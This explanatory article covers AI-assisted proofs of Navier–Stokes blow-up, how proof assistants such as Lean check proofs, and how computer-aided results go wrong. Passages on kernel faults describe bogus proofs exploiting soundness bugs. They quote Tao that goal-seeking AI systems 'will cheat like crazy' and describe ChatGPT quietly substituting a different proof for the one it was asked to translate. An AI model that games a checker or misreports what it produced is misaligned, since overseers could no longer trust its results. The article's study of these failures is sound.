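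Their proof relies on the wall of the cylinder. In September 2026, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar reported a candidate profile for a fluid that fills all of space, found with a neural network trained to satisfy the equations. Tao (2026) noted that the profile appeared numerically stable, but that no one had rigorously proved its stability and that doing so might take enormous effort. That November, Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved blow-up for the three-dimensional Euler equations with no outside force, and formalized the proof in Lean.

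### The Navier–Stokes equations without a force

Write u for the velocity of the fluid at each point and p for the pressure. The Navier–Stokes equations, in suitable units, are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = Δu and ∇ · u = 0.

The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid. The first two terms are its acceleration, ∇p is the push from differences in pressure, and Δu is friction, which evens out differences in velocity. The second equation makes the fluid incompressible, so squeezing it in one direction must stretch it in another, as OpenAI puts it in a paper on the same equations with an added force. The term (u · ∇)u causes the difficulty, because it lets the flow's motion reinforce itself.

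Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the Navier–Stokes equations always have solutions in a weak sense that permits infinite velocities. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth forever. On 20 November 2026, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that it need not.

The shape of their solution comes from a symmetry of the equations. Halving all lengths in a flow, running it four times as fast and doubling its velocities gives another flow that obeys the equations. The same works for any factor in place of 2. The simplest blow-up would look like a smaller and faster copy of itself at every scale, but theorems that Lei and Ren (2026) cite in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* exclude this under fairly natural conditions. Buckmaster and Alpöge's flow is discretely self-similar, meaning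 it matches a smaller copy of itself only at certain scales. In rescaled quantities it is therefore a repeating cycle instead of a fixed profile. It is also Type I, so its speed grows no faster than the symmetry suggests. When the time left falls by a factor of 100, the top speed rises by a factor of about 10.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the strategy as one of the expected paths to the result. It has two stages:

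- The numerical stage builds an approximate discretely self-similar solution.
- The second stage uses rigorous perturbation theory, the study of how a solution responds to small changes, to show that an exact solution lies near the approximate one.

This follows the pattern of Lanford's proof on a far larger scale, so the plan was known before AI systems helped carry it out. The achievement was finding a good enough approximation and proving every estimate the argument needs.

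The release, in Buckmaster's public GitHub repository *navier-stokes*, includes a paper and a Lean formalization. Tao calls the paper technically readable but says it needs more work before it is a proper write-up. Liu wrote in November that the Lean library had about 600,000 lines and that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not released the numerical part of the proof.

How much the missing part matters depends on what it contains. If it is only the program that found the approximate solution, the proof does not need it, although without it other mathematicians could not learn how the search worked. If it also contains the error bounds, then Lean has checked only that blow-up follows from those bounds, and anyone who wants to confirm the bounds needs the computation.

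Lean can also do such computations itself. The LeanCert library produces proofs of interval bounds and of the existence of roots, and Lean's kernel checks them like any other proof. This removes the need to trust a separate numerical program, but it is much slower than ordinary arithmetic because the computer has to justify every rounding.

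## How a proof assistant checks a proof, and what that costs

Lean's bounds on numbers are as reliable as its other theorems because the same small program checks both. That program builds on an idea from David Hilbert, who about a hundred years ago defined a proof as a list of formal statements in which each entry is an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". Checking such a list takes no insight, so a machine can do it.

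Hardly anyone writes proofs this way. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who has tried to publish one. The French mathematicians who wrote as Nicolas Bourbaki estimated that even the smallest proof at the start of their treatise would take several hundred symbols, and they decided to "very quickly abandon formalized mathematics" (quoted in Avigad and Harrison, 2014, *Formally Verified Mathematics*).

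### The kernel and the tactics

A proof assistant makes Hilbert's idea practical because software writes most of the symbols. People write definitions and statements in a formal language with exact rules. Programs called tactics turn short instructions, such as "use induction on n", into long chains of small steps. A program called the kernel then checks every step.

Tactics need not be reliable, because the kernel rejects any faulty step in their output. A tactic may contain thousands of lines of code, call an outside prover or pass on a language model's guess, and if it produces a faulty step, the user loses only time. Anyone who relies on the theorem has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the translation of the theorem into the formal language, but not the tactics. John Harrison's proof assistant HOL Light has a kernel of about 400 lines, few enough for a specialist to read.

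Kernels have bugs, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean, since fixed, that let a bogus proof through. Lean can export a finished proof to be checked by programs that other people wrote, so a faulty step would have to get past all of them.

### One idea from each system

Nicolaas de Bruijn started Automath in 1967. In a programming language every value has a type. For example, 3 is a whole number and "cat" is a piece of text. De Bruijn treated a statement as a type too, with its proofs as the values of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is then a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and checking a proof is the same job as checking that a program never adds a number to a piece of text. In 1977, L. S. van Benthem Jutting used Automath to formalize a whole book by Edmund Landau on the construction of the real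 numbers, but the system gave very little help with writing the formal proofs.

Robin Milner's LCF, from the 1970s, introduced the small trusted core. In LCF a theorem is a protected kind of data that only the basic rules of inference can create, though other code may combine these rules in any way. The program doesn't have to store the proof, since a theorem can exist only if the rules produced it.

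Andrzej Trybulec's Mizar, from 1973, brought formal proofs closer to ordinary mathematical writing. A list of tactics is hard to read because the reader has to work out what each command does to the goal. In Mizar, the user writes out the intermediate claims, as in a textbook proof, and the program fills in the small steps between them.

Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet began work on Coq, now called Rocq, in 1984. Its kernel can run programs written in its own formal language, so a calculation can count as a step in a proof. Lawrence Paulson started Isabelle in 1986 and made its logic replaceable, so the same software can work with set theory or other systems of axioms.

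Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2013. Its users build a single library, Mathlib, where every new definition has to fit the existing ones. A number theorist and a geometer who both need groups use the same definition, so they can use each other's theorems. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, put Mathlib at about 2.2 million lines and call it the largest unified library of formal mathematics.

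### A small proof from start to finish

In Lean, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number, that is, k + 1 for some k. Two rules define addition:

- n + 0 = n
- n + (k + 1) = (n + k) + 1

Both rules look at the second number. The statement n + 0 = n is therefore true by definition, but 0 + n = n needs a proof. This is one:

```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
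  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [Nat.add_succ, ih]
```

The first line names and states the theorem, and the word `by` introduces the tactics. At every point Lean displays the goal, which is what remains to be proved, and any facts available for proving it.

| Tactic | Goal before | Goal after |
|---|---|---|
| `induction n` | 0 + n = n | Two goals: 0 + 0 = 0, and 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1 with the fact `ih`: 0 + k = k |
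| `rfl` | 0 + 0 = 0 | None |
| `rw` with `Nat.add_succ` | 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1 | (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1 |
| `rw` with `ih` | (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1 | k + 1 = k + 1, which `rw` closes by itself |

The tactic `rfl` proves an equation whose two sides compute to the same thing. The tactic `rw` replaces one side of a known equation with the other. `Nat.add_succ` is the second rule of addition, and `ih`, the induction hypothesis, is the assumption that the theorem holds for k.

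The kernel never sees these instructions. It receives a single expression, which in shortened form is

```
Nat.rec (Eq.refl 0) (fun k ih => congrArg Nat.succ ih) n
```

`Nat.rec` is the principle of induction. It needs a proof for 0 and a function that turns a proof for any k into a proof for k + 1, and it returns a proof for n. The kernel works out the type of each part and compares it with the type required:

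1. `Eq.refl 0` proves 0 = 0, but the case requires 0 + 0 = 0. The kernel applies the first rule of addition to 0 + 0, gets 0, and accepts.
2. `congrArg Nat.succ ih` adds 1 to both sides of `ih` and so proves (0 + k) + 1 = k + 1. The case requires 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1, which the second rule of addition turns into the same statement.
3. Both parts fit, so the whole expression has the type 0 + n = n, which is the theorem.

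The expression that the tactics produce is longer, because `rw` records each replacement, but the kernel checks it in the same way. If someone replaced the whole proof with `rfl`, Lean would have to compute 0 + n and get n to accept it. Neither rule of addition applies, because the second number is an unknown n, so Lean would report an error even though the statement is true.

### Three theorems and their formal proofs

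The four-colour theorem was the first famous theorem to get a formal proof of this kind after a long dispute about computers. Georges Gonthier finished the proof in Coq in 2005, after working with Benjamin Werner on part of it. It has about 60,000 lines and starts from the 1997 version of the proof, which uses 633 configurations.

A kernel cannot inspect a drawing for crossings, so Gonthier described graphs with hypermaps, which turn the question into a count. Each edge has two darts, one at each end. One permutation swaps the two darts of each edge, another moves each dart to the next one around its vertex, and a third does the same around each region. A triangle has 6 darts, which the permutations split into 8 cycles: 3 for the edges, 3 for the vertices and 2 for the regions (inside and outside). A connected graph described this way fits in the plane without crossings exactly when the cycles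 outnumber the darts by 2. This is Euler's formula V − E + F = 2, since there are 2E darts and V + E + F cycles.

To check the configurations, Gonthier wrote the reducibility test as a program inside Coq and proved that it returns "yes" only for reducible configurations. Coq's kernel then ran the program on the list. In *The Four Colour Theorem: Engineering of a Formal Proof* (2008), Gonthier says that people need to review only the statement of the theorem, and that Coq checks the other 99.8% of the text.

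Gonthier next turned to a theorem whose proof uses no computer calculation. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963 that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, which roughly means it is built from commutative pieces. Their proof filled 255 journal pages. From 2006 to 2012, fifteen people formalized it in Coq, in about 150,000 lines with 4,000 definitions and 13,000 lemmas and theorems. Much of this was a library on groups, linear algebra and Galois theory, which the proof needed and Coq lacked. Avigad and Harrison report that the team found many errors and gaps in the published texts, some hard to repair but none fatal.

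The liquid tensor experiment began in December 2020, when Peter Scholze publicly challenged users of proof assistants to formalize a theorem about real vector spaces. He and Dustin Clausen were rebuilding the foundations of analysis so that methods from algebra would work there, and much of that project depended on the theorem. Scholze had spent much of 2019 on the proof but still had doubts about it, and he suspected that nobody else had checked the details.

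Johan Commelin led the work in Lean, and more than a dozen people contributed. They finished the technical core, the part that worried Scholze most, in about six months. The full theorem took until July 2022, mainly because Mathlib lacked much of the algebra needed to state it. The group had to formalize a standard lemma on convex shapes, which made Scholze realize that the argument turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about whole numbers. Commelin also found a simpler construction to replace a difficult theorem used in the original proof. Spelling out every step sometimes helps people notice which steps matter, though the kernel plays no part in that.

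### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the usual stack of oranges. If the balls have radius 1, a cube of side 2√2 in that stack contains the volume of four balls, so the balls fill π/√18 of the space, about 74.05%. An arrangement may involve infinitely many balls, so a proof has to turn the question into a finite one. László Fejes Tóth suggested in 1953 that it could be reduced to a calculation about one ball and its neighbours.

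Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson carried out such a plan in 1998. The central inequality is easiest to state in the simplified form that Hales used later. Give every neighbour of a ball a weight that depends on the distance d between the two centres:

weight = (2.52 − d)/0.52 if d is at most 2.52, and 0 otherwise.

A neighbour that touches the ball has d = 2 and weight 1. By the inequality, the weights around any ball add up to at most 12. In the stack of oranges, every ball touches twelve others and the next nearest centres are 2.83 away, so the total is exactly 12. A second inequality, about how space is divided among nearby balls, then gives the bound on density.

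To prove the inequality, suppose that some ball has neighbours with a total above 12.

1. Join two neighbours if their centres are at most 2.52 apart. This gives a graph on a sphere, and an argument by hand shows that the graph must meet a list of conditions. Hales called such graphs tame.
2. A program lists all tame graphs.
3. For each graph, a program uses linear programming, a method of finding the largest value of a sum under linear constraints, to show that the total cannot exceed 12.
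4. The constraints come from about 1,000 nonlinear inequalities between distances, angles and volumes. Programs prove these with interval arithmetic.

The 1998 proof used a more complicated score than these weights. Hales submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics* as 300 pages of mathematics and about 40,000 lines of code. Twelve referees studied it for four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. The editor, Robert MacPherson, wrote that they had not been able to certify the proof and never would, because they had "run out of energy". The journal published it anyway and afterwards stopped trying to check the code in computer-assisted proofs.

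Hales was not satisfied with 99% and in 2003 started Flyspeck, a project to formalize the proof, which he estimated would take 20 person-years. The team finished in August 2014, and the paper has 22 authors. Most of the proof is in HOL Light, and the list of tame graphs is in Isabelle. For the inequalities in steps 3 and 4, fast, unverified programs searched for certificates, and HOL Light rebuilt each one as a full proof that its kernel checked. The nonlinear inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor-hours.

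Tobias Nipkow, Gertrud Bauer and Paula Schultz used a different method for the graphs. They defined the listing program inside Isabelle and proved that it misses no graph. They then had Isabelle translate it into an ordinary program and ran that outside the kernel, which is much faster but requires trusting the translation and the compiler. They had already applied the method to the 1998 proof and found that Hales's list was complete but contained 5,128 graphs when 2,771 were enough.

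No single kernel checked the whole proof of the Kepler conjecture. The final theorem in HOL Light is that the conjecture holds if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of graphs is complete. Many separate runs proved the inequalities, and Isabelle proved that the list is complete. A reader still has to confirm that the completeness condition in HOL Light means the same as the theorem in Isabelle, but the comparison is short, while the referees had to follow 300 pages.

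The formal statement is also short. Take any set of points in space in which no two are closer than 2. Then there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, at most

πr³/√18 + c·r²

of the points lie within distance r of the origin. The first term is the number of balls at Kepler's density, and the second allows for the balls near the edge. Anyone who agrees that this is the Kepler conjecture need not read the rest.

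### What a page cost before language models

Avigad and Harrison estimated in 2014 that an expert in ideal conditions could formalize half a page to a page of a serious mathematical text in a long, uninterrupted day. In three examples that Freek Wiedijk measured, the formal text was about four times as long as the original. At the expert's pace, one person would need one to two and a half years to formalize the 255-page proof of the odd order theorem. The team took six years, since conditions are rarely ideal and people first have to formalize the background that a proof relies on. Hales's estimate for Flyspeck works out to about 15 working days per page for 300 pages, including some time spent on the code.

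Much of the work of formalizing a proof goes into steps that no reader would question. Hartnett describes in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* how Terence Tao learned Lean in October 2023 by formalizing a 10-page paper on Maclaurin's inequality. Tao expected this to take a week, but it took nearly a month. The easy parts were harder to formalize than the difficult ones. It was obvious in the paper that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3, but in Lean Tao had to find the library lemma for this. Tao also had to specify each time whether a 3 was a natural number, an integer or a real number, which are different objects in Lean.

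Tao's next project took less calendar time because many people shared the work. Tao, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners had just proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, about sets of numbers that have few different sums. Yaël Dillies set up a plan of the proof in 13 sections, and Tao cut these into lemmas of about five lines each. Volunteers claimed lemmas in an online chat, and Lean checked their work, so Tao didn't have to. They finished in about three weeks. The proof was a good choice because most of what it needed was already in Mathlib. Commelin pointed out that a project without Tao's name on it would attract less help.

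### The price falls

A language model can work like one of Tao's volunteers, writing a piece of formal proof, reading the error messages and trying again. The kernel checks the result, so nobody has to trust the model. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes doing this with a very simple setup. Josef Urban, who was also on the Flyspeck team, gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex James Munkres's topology textbook and a file of rules. A script sent the same short instruction whenever the agent stopped, perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 times in all.

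Between 22 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, the agent wrote about 130,000 lines for Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant, including a proof of more than 10,000 lines for the Tietze extension theorem. It did not finish the textbook. Urban's share of the subscription fee for those two weeks was about $100, but a flat fee is a poor guide to what the computing cost OpenAI.

Gloeckle and colleagues reported in March 2026 that their system had formalized a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, more than 500 pages long, in a week. They organized about 30,000 runs of Claude 4.5 Opus like the staff of a software company. Some agents wrote the statements and others the proofs, and each contribution needed approval from one reviewer for the mathematics and another for the code. The estimated cost was $100,000, or about $200 a page, which they compare with the salaries of a human team.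 Avigad and Harrison estimate that an expert needs one or two days to formalize a page, so the system cost about as much as human experts would have, but it took a week instead of years.

About half of the input to the models went to agents that never finished because of technical problems. Others did unnecessary work, such as developing a theory of domino tilings for a formula that the textbook only cites. Agents working on different chapters defined the same kind of partition three times, and the attempt to merge the definitions briefly produced a fourth. Gloeckle and colleagues expected that better organization alone could make the work 3 to 10 times cheaper.

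In April 2026, *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* reported a complete formalization of the book Urban had used. One language-model agent produced it in 24 working days, with some human steering. At 85,472 lines, it is much shorter than Urban's unfinished version, probably because Isabelle's automatic provers can fill in small steps that must be written out in Megalodon.

The amount of formal text per page varies a great deal:

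| Source text | Formalized by | Pages | Lines | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem (2012) | People | 255 | 150,000 | 590 |
| Combinatorics textbook (2026) | Language models | 500 | 130,000 | 260 |
| Topology textbook, in Isabelle (2026) | Language models | 241 | 85,472 | 355 |
| Sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions (2026) | People, then language models | 40 | 200,000 | 5,000 |
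| Twenty papers on optimization (2026) | Language models | 411 | 110,910 | 270 |

The fourth row covers a problem related to the Kepler conjecture. Maryna Viazovska found the densest packing of balls in 8 dimensions, and with others the densest in 24. People set up the formal project, and a system from Math, Inc. completed it. Research articles leave out more than textbooks and rely on more background, so each page takes much more formal text. The optimization papers are also research, but Bai and colleagues had already formalized part of a standard book as a foundation for them.

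As late as May 2026, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told *Nature* that "there's only a handful of problems you can formalize" (Castelvecchi 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. It seemed too hard to formalize quickly. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long and depends on thousands more. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize a modern version, but had promised only to reduce it to results known in the 1980s.

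Claude completed a formal proof in 11 days that August. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of how all the statements depend on one another, so that agents can choose what to prove next. People contributed only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional remarks about priorities.

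A timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* shows that the agents badly overestimated how long their proofs would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish proving a theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished that evening. They expected a theorem by Kenneth Ribet to take months, but proved the case they needed by the eleventh day. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early.

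The proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, and in September Anthropic called it the largest Lean proof constructed up to then. It relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent programs checked it. Its main argument covers prime exponents from 17 up, and an earlier formalization by other mathematicians covers the smaller ones.

Buzzard compiled the proof and confirmed that it checks out. In *FLT* (2026), on the blog Xena, he compares the 11 days with the five-year grant but wonders whether Anthropic spent more money. Anthropic reports about six billion output tokens, nearly eleven times as many as the combinatorics textbook took. If token prices and the ratio of input to output were the same as for the textbook, the run cost about a million dollars, roughly as much as Buzzard's grant. This estimate is rough because the model was different and Anthropic does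 not pay its own list prices.

For ordinary papers the cost has fallen much further. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *Paper2Lean*, that their system had formalized twenty research papers on optimization. One agent translates each statement, another compares it with the paper, and others plan and write the proofs in order of dependence. The system used about 2.2 billion tokens for 411 pages, or 5.4 million a page. The combinatorics textbook had taken about 167 million a page eight months earlier. At the same average price per token, a page would now cost less than $10 instead of $200. The estimate leaves out the final tidying of the proofs and the work on the foundation. The papers are also a favourable case, because they cover a narrow subject and share a foundation. Even among them, the formalizations ranged from fewer than 90 lines a page to about 680.

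People no longer have to write Lean themselves, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked in September, but somebody still has to check that the Lean statements match the paper. Two experts checked each of the twenty papers and found that 21 of 494 items did not match, although Lean had accepted all of them. As of July, *EconCSLib* (2026), a collection of 24 formalized papers on economics and computation with almost a million lines of Lean, had not yet been reviewed this way. Reviewers need to read only a paper's definitions and main statements, not its proofs, so this is much less work than refereeing, but the effort required has not fallen nearly as fast as the effort of writing Lean.

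Formalizing one paper after another also doesn't produce a good library. Anthropic says most of its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept, and Buzzard found that it took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a 96-core machine. Gloeckle and colleagues think 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks would have to be formalized to give most modern research a formal foundation. At their price of $100,000 a book, that would cost $100 million to $1 billion.

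## How computer-aided results go wrong and how to check them

Formal proofs have become easy to produce, but many computer-aided results are still presented as a number, the output of a search, or a long text in English. Earlier results that turned out to be wrong, and especially the signs that revealed their errors, can help readers decide whether to believe a new one.

### Faulty hardware

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Viggo Brun proved in 1919 that the sum of their reciprocals, (1/3 + 1/5) + (1/5 + 1/7) + (1/11 + 1/13) + …, is finite. The sum is about 1.902. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was computing it over longer and longer ranges on several personal computers. In June, shortly after adding a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor, Nicely noticed that some results were inconsistent. Nicely took until October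 to rule out the program and every part of the machine other than the processor.

The fault was in the processor's division. The Pentium got 1/824,633,702,441 wrong after the eighth digit, so multiplying its answer by 824,633,702,441 gave 0.99999999627 instead of 1. The chip worked out a quotient piece by piece, as in long division, and looked up each piece in a built-in table, where five entries that should have held 2 held 0. Most divisions never use those entries, and Intel estimated that one random division in nine billion went wrong. The resulting error could be large. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, the Pentium gave 1.33373… instead of 1.33382…. Multiplying back gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too small.

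A second run could expose the memory errors that Lam's team expected from the CRAY-1A, because those errors were random. The Pentium's error was part of the chip's design, so a second run on the same chip would have repeated it. Nicely could detect it because the other computers had different processors.

### Faulty programs

In 2013 Antonio Durán, Mario Pérez and Juan Varona found that Mathematica, a widely used program for algebra, was miscalculating determinants. A determinant is a number obtained from a square table by multiplying and adding its entries. If the entries are whole numbers, it can be calculated exactly, without rounding. Mathematica's answers disagreed with those of another program, Maple, and it could return two different values for the same table. The errors appeared only when the entries were very large. The three mathematicians could not have found the problem by checking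 their own code, which was correct.

Compilers, which translate a program into instructions for the processor, have bugs too. One such bug made the SAT solver MiniSat report that a solvable formula had no solution.

The usual way to check a computed result is to write a second program, preferably with different people and different underlying software. This helps most if people compare intermediate counts as well as final answers, as the searches for a projective plane of order 10 showed.

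### An incomplete list of cases

In 1918 Karl Reinhardt described five types of convex pentagon that tile the plane. Richard Kershner added three in 1968 and announced that the list of eight was complete, but omitted the proof because it was long. In 1975 Martin Gardner presented the list in a magazine column, and a reader, Richard James, sent in a ninth type. Marjorie Rice, an amateur, then found four more. Rolf Stein found the fourteenth in 1985, and three mathematicians found the fifteenth by computer in 2015. Michaël Rao proved in 2017 that there are no others. He showed that any such pentagon must satisfy one of 371 sets of conditions on its angles, and used a program to search each set for tilings.

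A new pentagon was enough to refute Kershner's claim, but most gaps are harder to find, and somebody has to read the argument. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt checked about 40% of the part of the four-colour proof that Appel and Haken had done by hand, and found a real mistake in the discharging, which they repaired. The programs could not have exposed it because they tested only the configurations on the list.

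### Faults in a proof assistant's kernel

The kernel of a proof assistant is also a program, so it can have bugs. The worst kind, a soundness bug, lets someone prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1, from which any statement follows.

Coq's *critical-bugs.md* is a public list of serious bugs found in Coq, now called Rocq, since version 8.0. The edition for version 8.20 lists 49 fixed bugs and 6 open ones. One routine for fast evaluation confused the options in definitions that had more than 256 of them. Another treated True and False as the same because of how it translated names into a different programming language. A fault in the check on recursive definitions probably dated from version 5.10 and lasted until December 2008. Enrico Tassi found another bug by running Coq's separate checking program on a large library, and according to its entry, people could trigger it by mistake. Two of the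 open bugs can hide that a proof switched off a safety check, but the checking program catches both.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker by Chris Bailey. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by skybrian, gives Leonardo de Moura's explanation at length. In certain nested definitions, Lean's kernel dropped unused parameters before checking them, so a proof could put nonsense there. Nanoda checked those parameters but failed to check a name in another kind of expression, and the proof used an expression that passed both checkers because of these gaps. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the method to a short proof of a contradiction, which showed that the fault was in Lean, and the developers posted a fix an hour after the report.

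The release notes of 21 August, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), describe four more ways to get a contradiction or a wrong result past the kernel:

| Fault | What went wrong | Did it affect nanoda? |
|---|---|---|
| Test for statements | The kernel sometimes answered "not a statement" when it should have reported an error. | Yes, nanoda accepted the bogus proof too. |
| Stored comparisons | The kernel chained together equalities it had already confirmed, which its method of comparison does not allow, so answers depended on the order of the questions. | No |
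| Overflowing counter | On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a 32-bit counter could run over and corrupt the memory. | No |
| Arithmetic library | Versions of the GMP library before 6.3.0 made mistakes in rare cases. | Checkers that do not use GMP catch the errors. |

Trail of Bits produced its bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by exploiting another fault, in a function outside the kernel that cuts up strings of text.

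An ordinary proof is unlikely to run into such a fault by accident. The Collatz proof worked only because it sent a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would have caught the problem. A language model that tries everything until Lean accepts a proof is more dangerous. Tao says in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve" it. Such models are also good at finding faults before they are exploited. Patrick Hulin found a kernel bug in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the bug in the stored comparisons with the help of internal models.

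Lawrence Paulson, who started Isabelle, writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and that another could turn up tomorrow. One response is to test checkers on proofs that are known to be bad. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* reports that one experimental checker rejected all 49 bogus proofs and accepted 100 of the 102 it should have accepted.

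### A formal statement that does not say what people meant

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement is the intended one. Small conventions can cause errors, such as Lean's rules that subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 5 = 0, and that dividing 1 by 0 gives 0. If an English sentence relies on the unstated assumption that a subtraction makes sense, a literal translation may be false or trivially true. Leaving out a condition can cause the same problem. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem without the word "positive" is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Experts who checked the Lean versions of twenty optimization papers found that such errors are not rare.

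The forced Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 shows that a formal statement can follow the official wording and still miss what most specialists had in mind. Charles Fefferman's text for the Clay Mathematics Institute contains four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles the Millennium Prize problem:

- A: Without an outside force, every flow in infinite space that starts smooth, with suitable decay at infinity, stays smooth forever.
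- B: The same holds for flows that repeat periodically in space.
- C: In infinite space, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no solution stays smooth forever.
- D: The same holds for periodic flows.

C is not the opposite of A, because C allows a force and A does not. Both could be true at once.

The force f enters on the right of the equation:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f.

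Blow-up is easy to arrange if f can be anything. Any incompressible flow whose speed becomes infinite will do, with f defined as whatever makes the two sides of the equation equal. Normally that f becomes infinite too. The difficulty is designing the flow so that the growing terms cancel and f remains smooth. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had come close, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. They built a blow-up from an infinite cascade of layers, each with a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth.

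OpenAI's agents closed that gap and proved C and D. In the flow they found, the fluid starts at rest, and a vortex spirals inward, shrinks and speeds up without limit in finite time, while the total energy stays finite. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce the Lean version, which has about 230,000 lines. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

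Fefferman told Quanta he was "thrilled that the problem was solved", but others were less impressed with the choice of problem. Scientific American reports that most experts leave the force out of the problem because they assume it makes no difference to blow-up. Liu says the forced version is generally expected to be much easier, and calls it less interesting. Because a proof of C leaves A open, the proof for the unforced version that Buckmaster and Alpöge released in November answered a question that OpenAI's proof had not.

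Liu also mentions a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one. The source Liu cites, however, makes a different complaint. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that Lean has established the theorem. They object that the Lean proof does not follow the written paper and therefore cannot vouch for it. They give two examples:

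- One lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a solution by derivatives of a given function. The paper uses m + 4 of them, and the Lean proof uses m + 5. Both arguments add up infinitely many terms, one for each pair of whole-number frequencies. The paper's terms shrink like the third power of the frequency and Lean's like the fourth, which costs one more derivative.
- A bound on the effect of the pressure involves only the velocity in the paper. In Lean it also involves the derivatives of the velocity, and the argument is different.

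Neither change necessarily affects the theorem. The functions in the lemma are smooth, so if a fourth extra derivative exists, a fifth does too. But a mathematician who uses the paper's version of the lemma elsewhere has no formal proof of it.

In a toy example, Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a wrong proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The wrong proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0. ChatGPT instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. If Lean's approval is the only test, nothing ensures that the Lean proof follows the original argument.

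Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical English. That rules out a perfect automatic translator, but a specialist can still compare one page of Lean definitions with one page of English.

### Errors in proofs written by language models

Tao says in Live Science that a bad proof by a human author often used to look bad, because weak mathematicians also wrote badly and stressed the wrong things. Language models write proofs that look convincing whether they are right or wrong, so readers can no longer rely on that sign.

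In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, from an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. About half were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, which is a poor estimate of the share with mistakes because it counts only what readers noticed in the first few days.

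A closer check by OSVerify, a verification agent that Liu helped develop, gave much worse results. Its proposer splits a proof into pieces and lists possible errors, and its validator examines each suspected error separately and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of the eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems that it checked. Experts confirmed the mistakes, all of which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The proofs were faulty, but the main conclusions survived revision and still appear to be true. Eleven papers on famous problems are not a random sample, and nobody knows the error rate for the other 711.

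Tests with known answers give a better idea of what such agents miss. This table shows the percentage of wrong proofs that each method rejected when it could reject at most 5% of the correct ones:

| Test | One model as judge | Majority vote of 16 samples | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition problems | 0 | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard2Verify benchmark | 54.4 | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
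| Research lemmas (First Proof) | 0 | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

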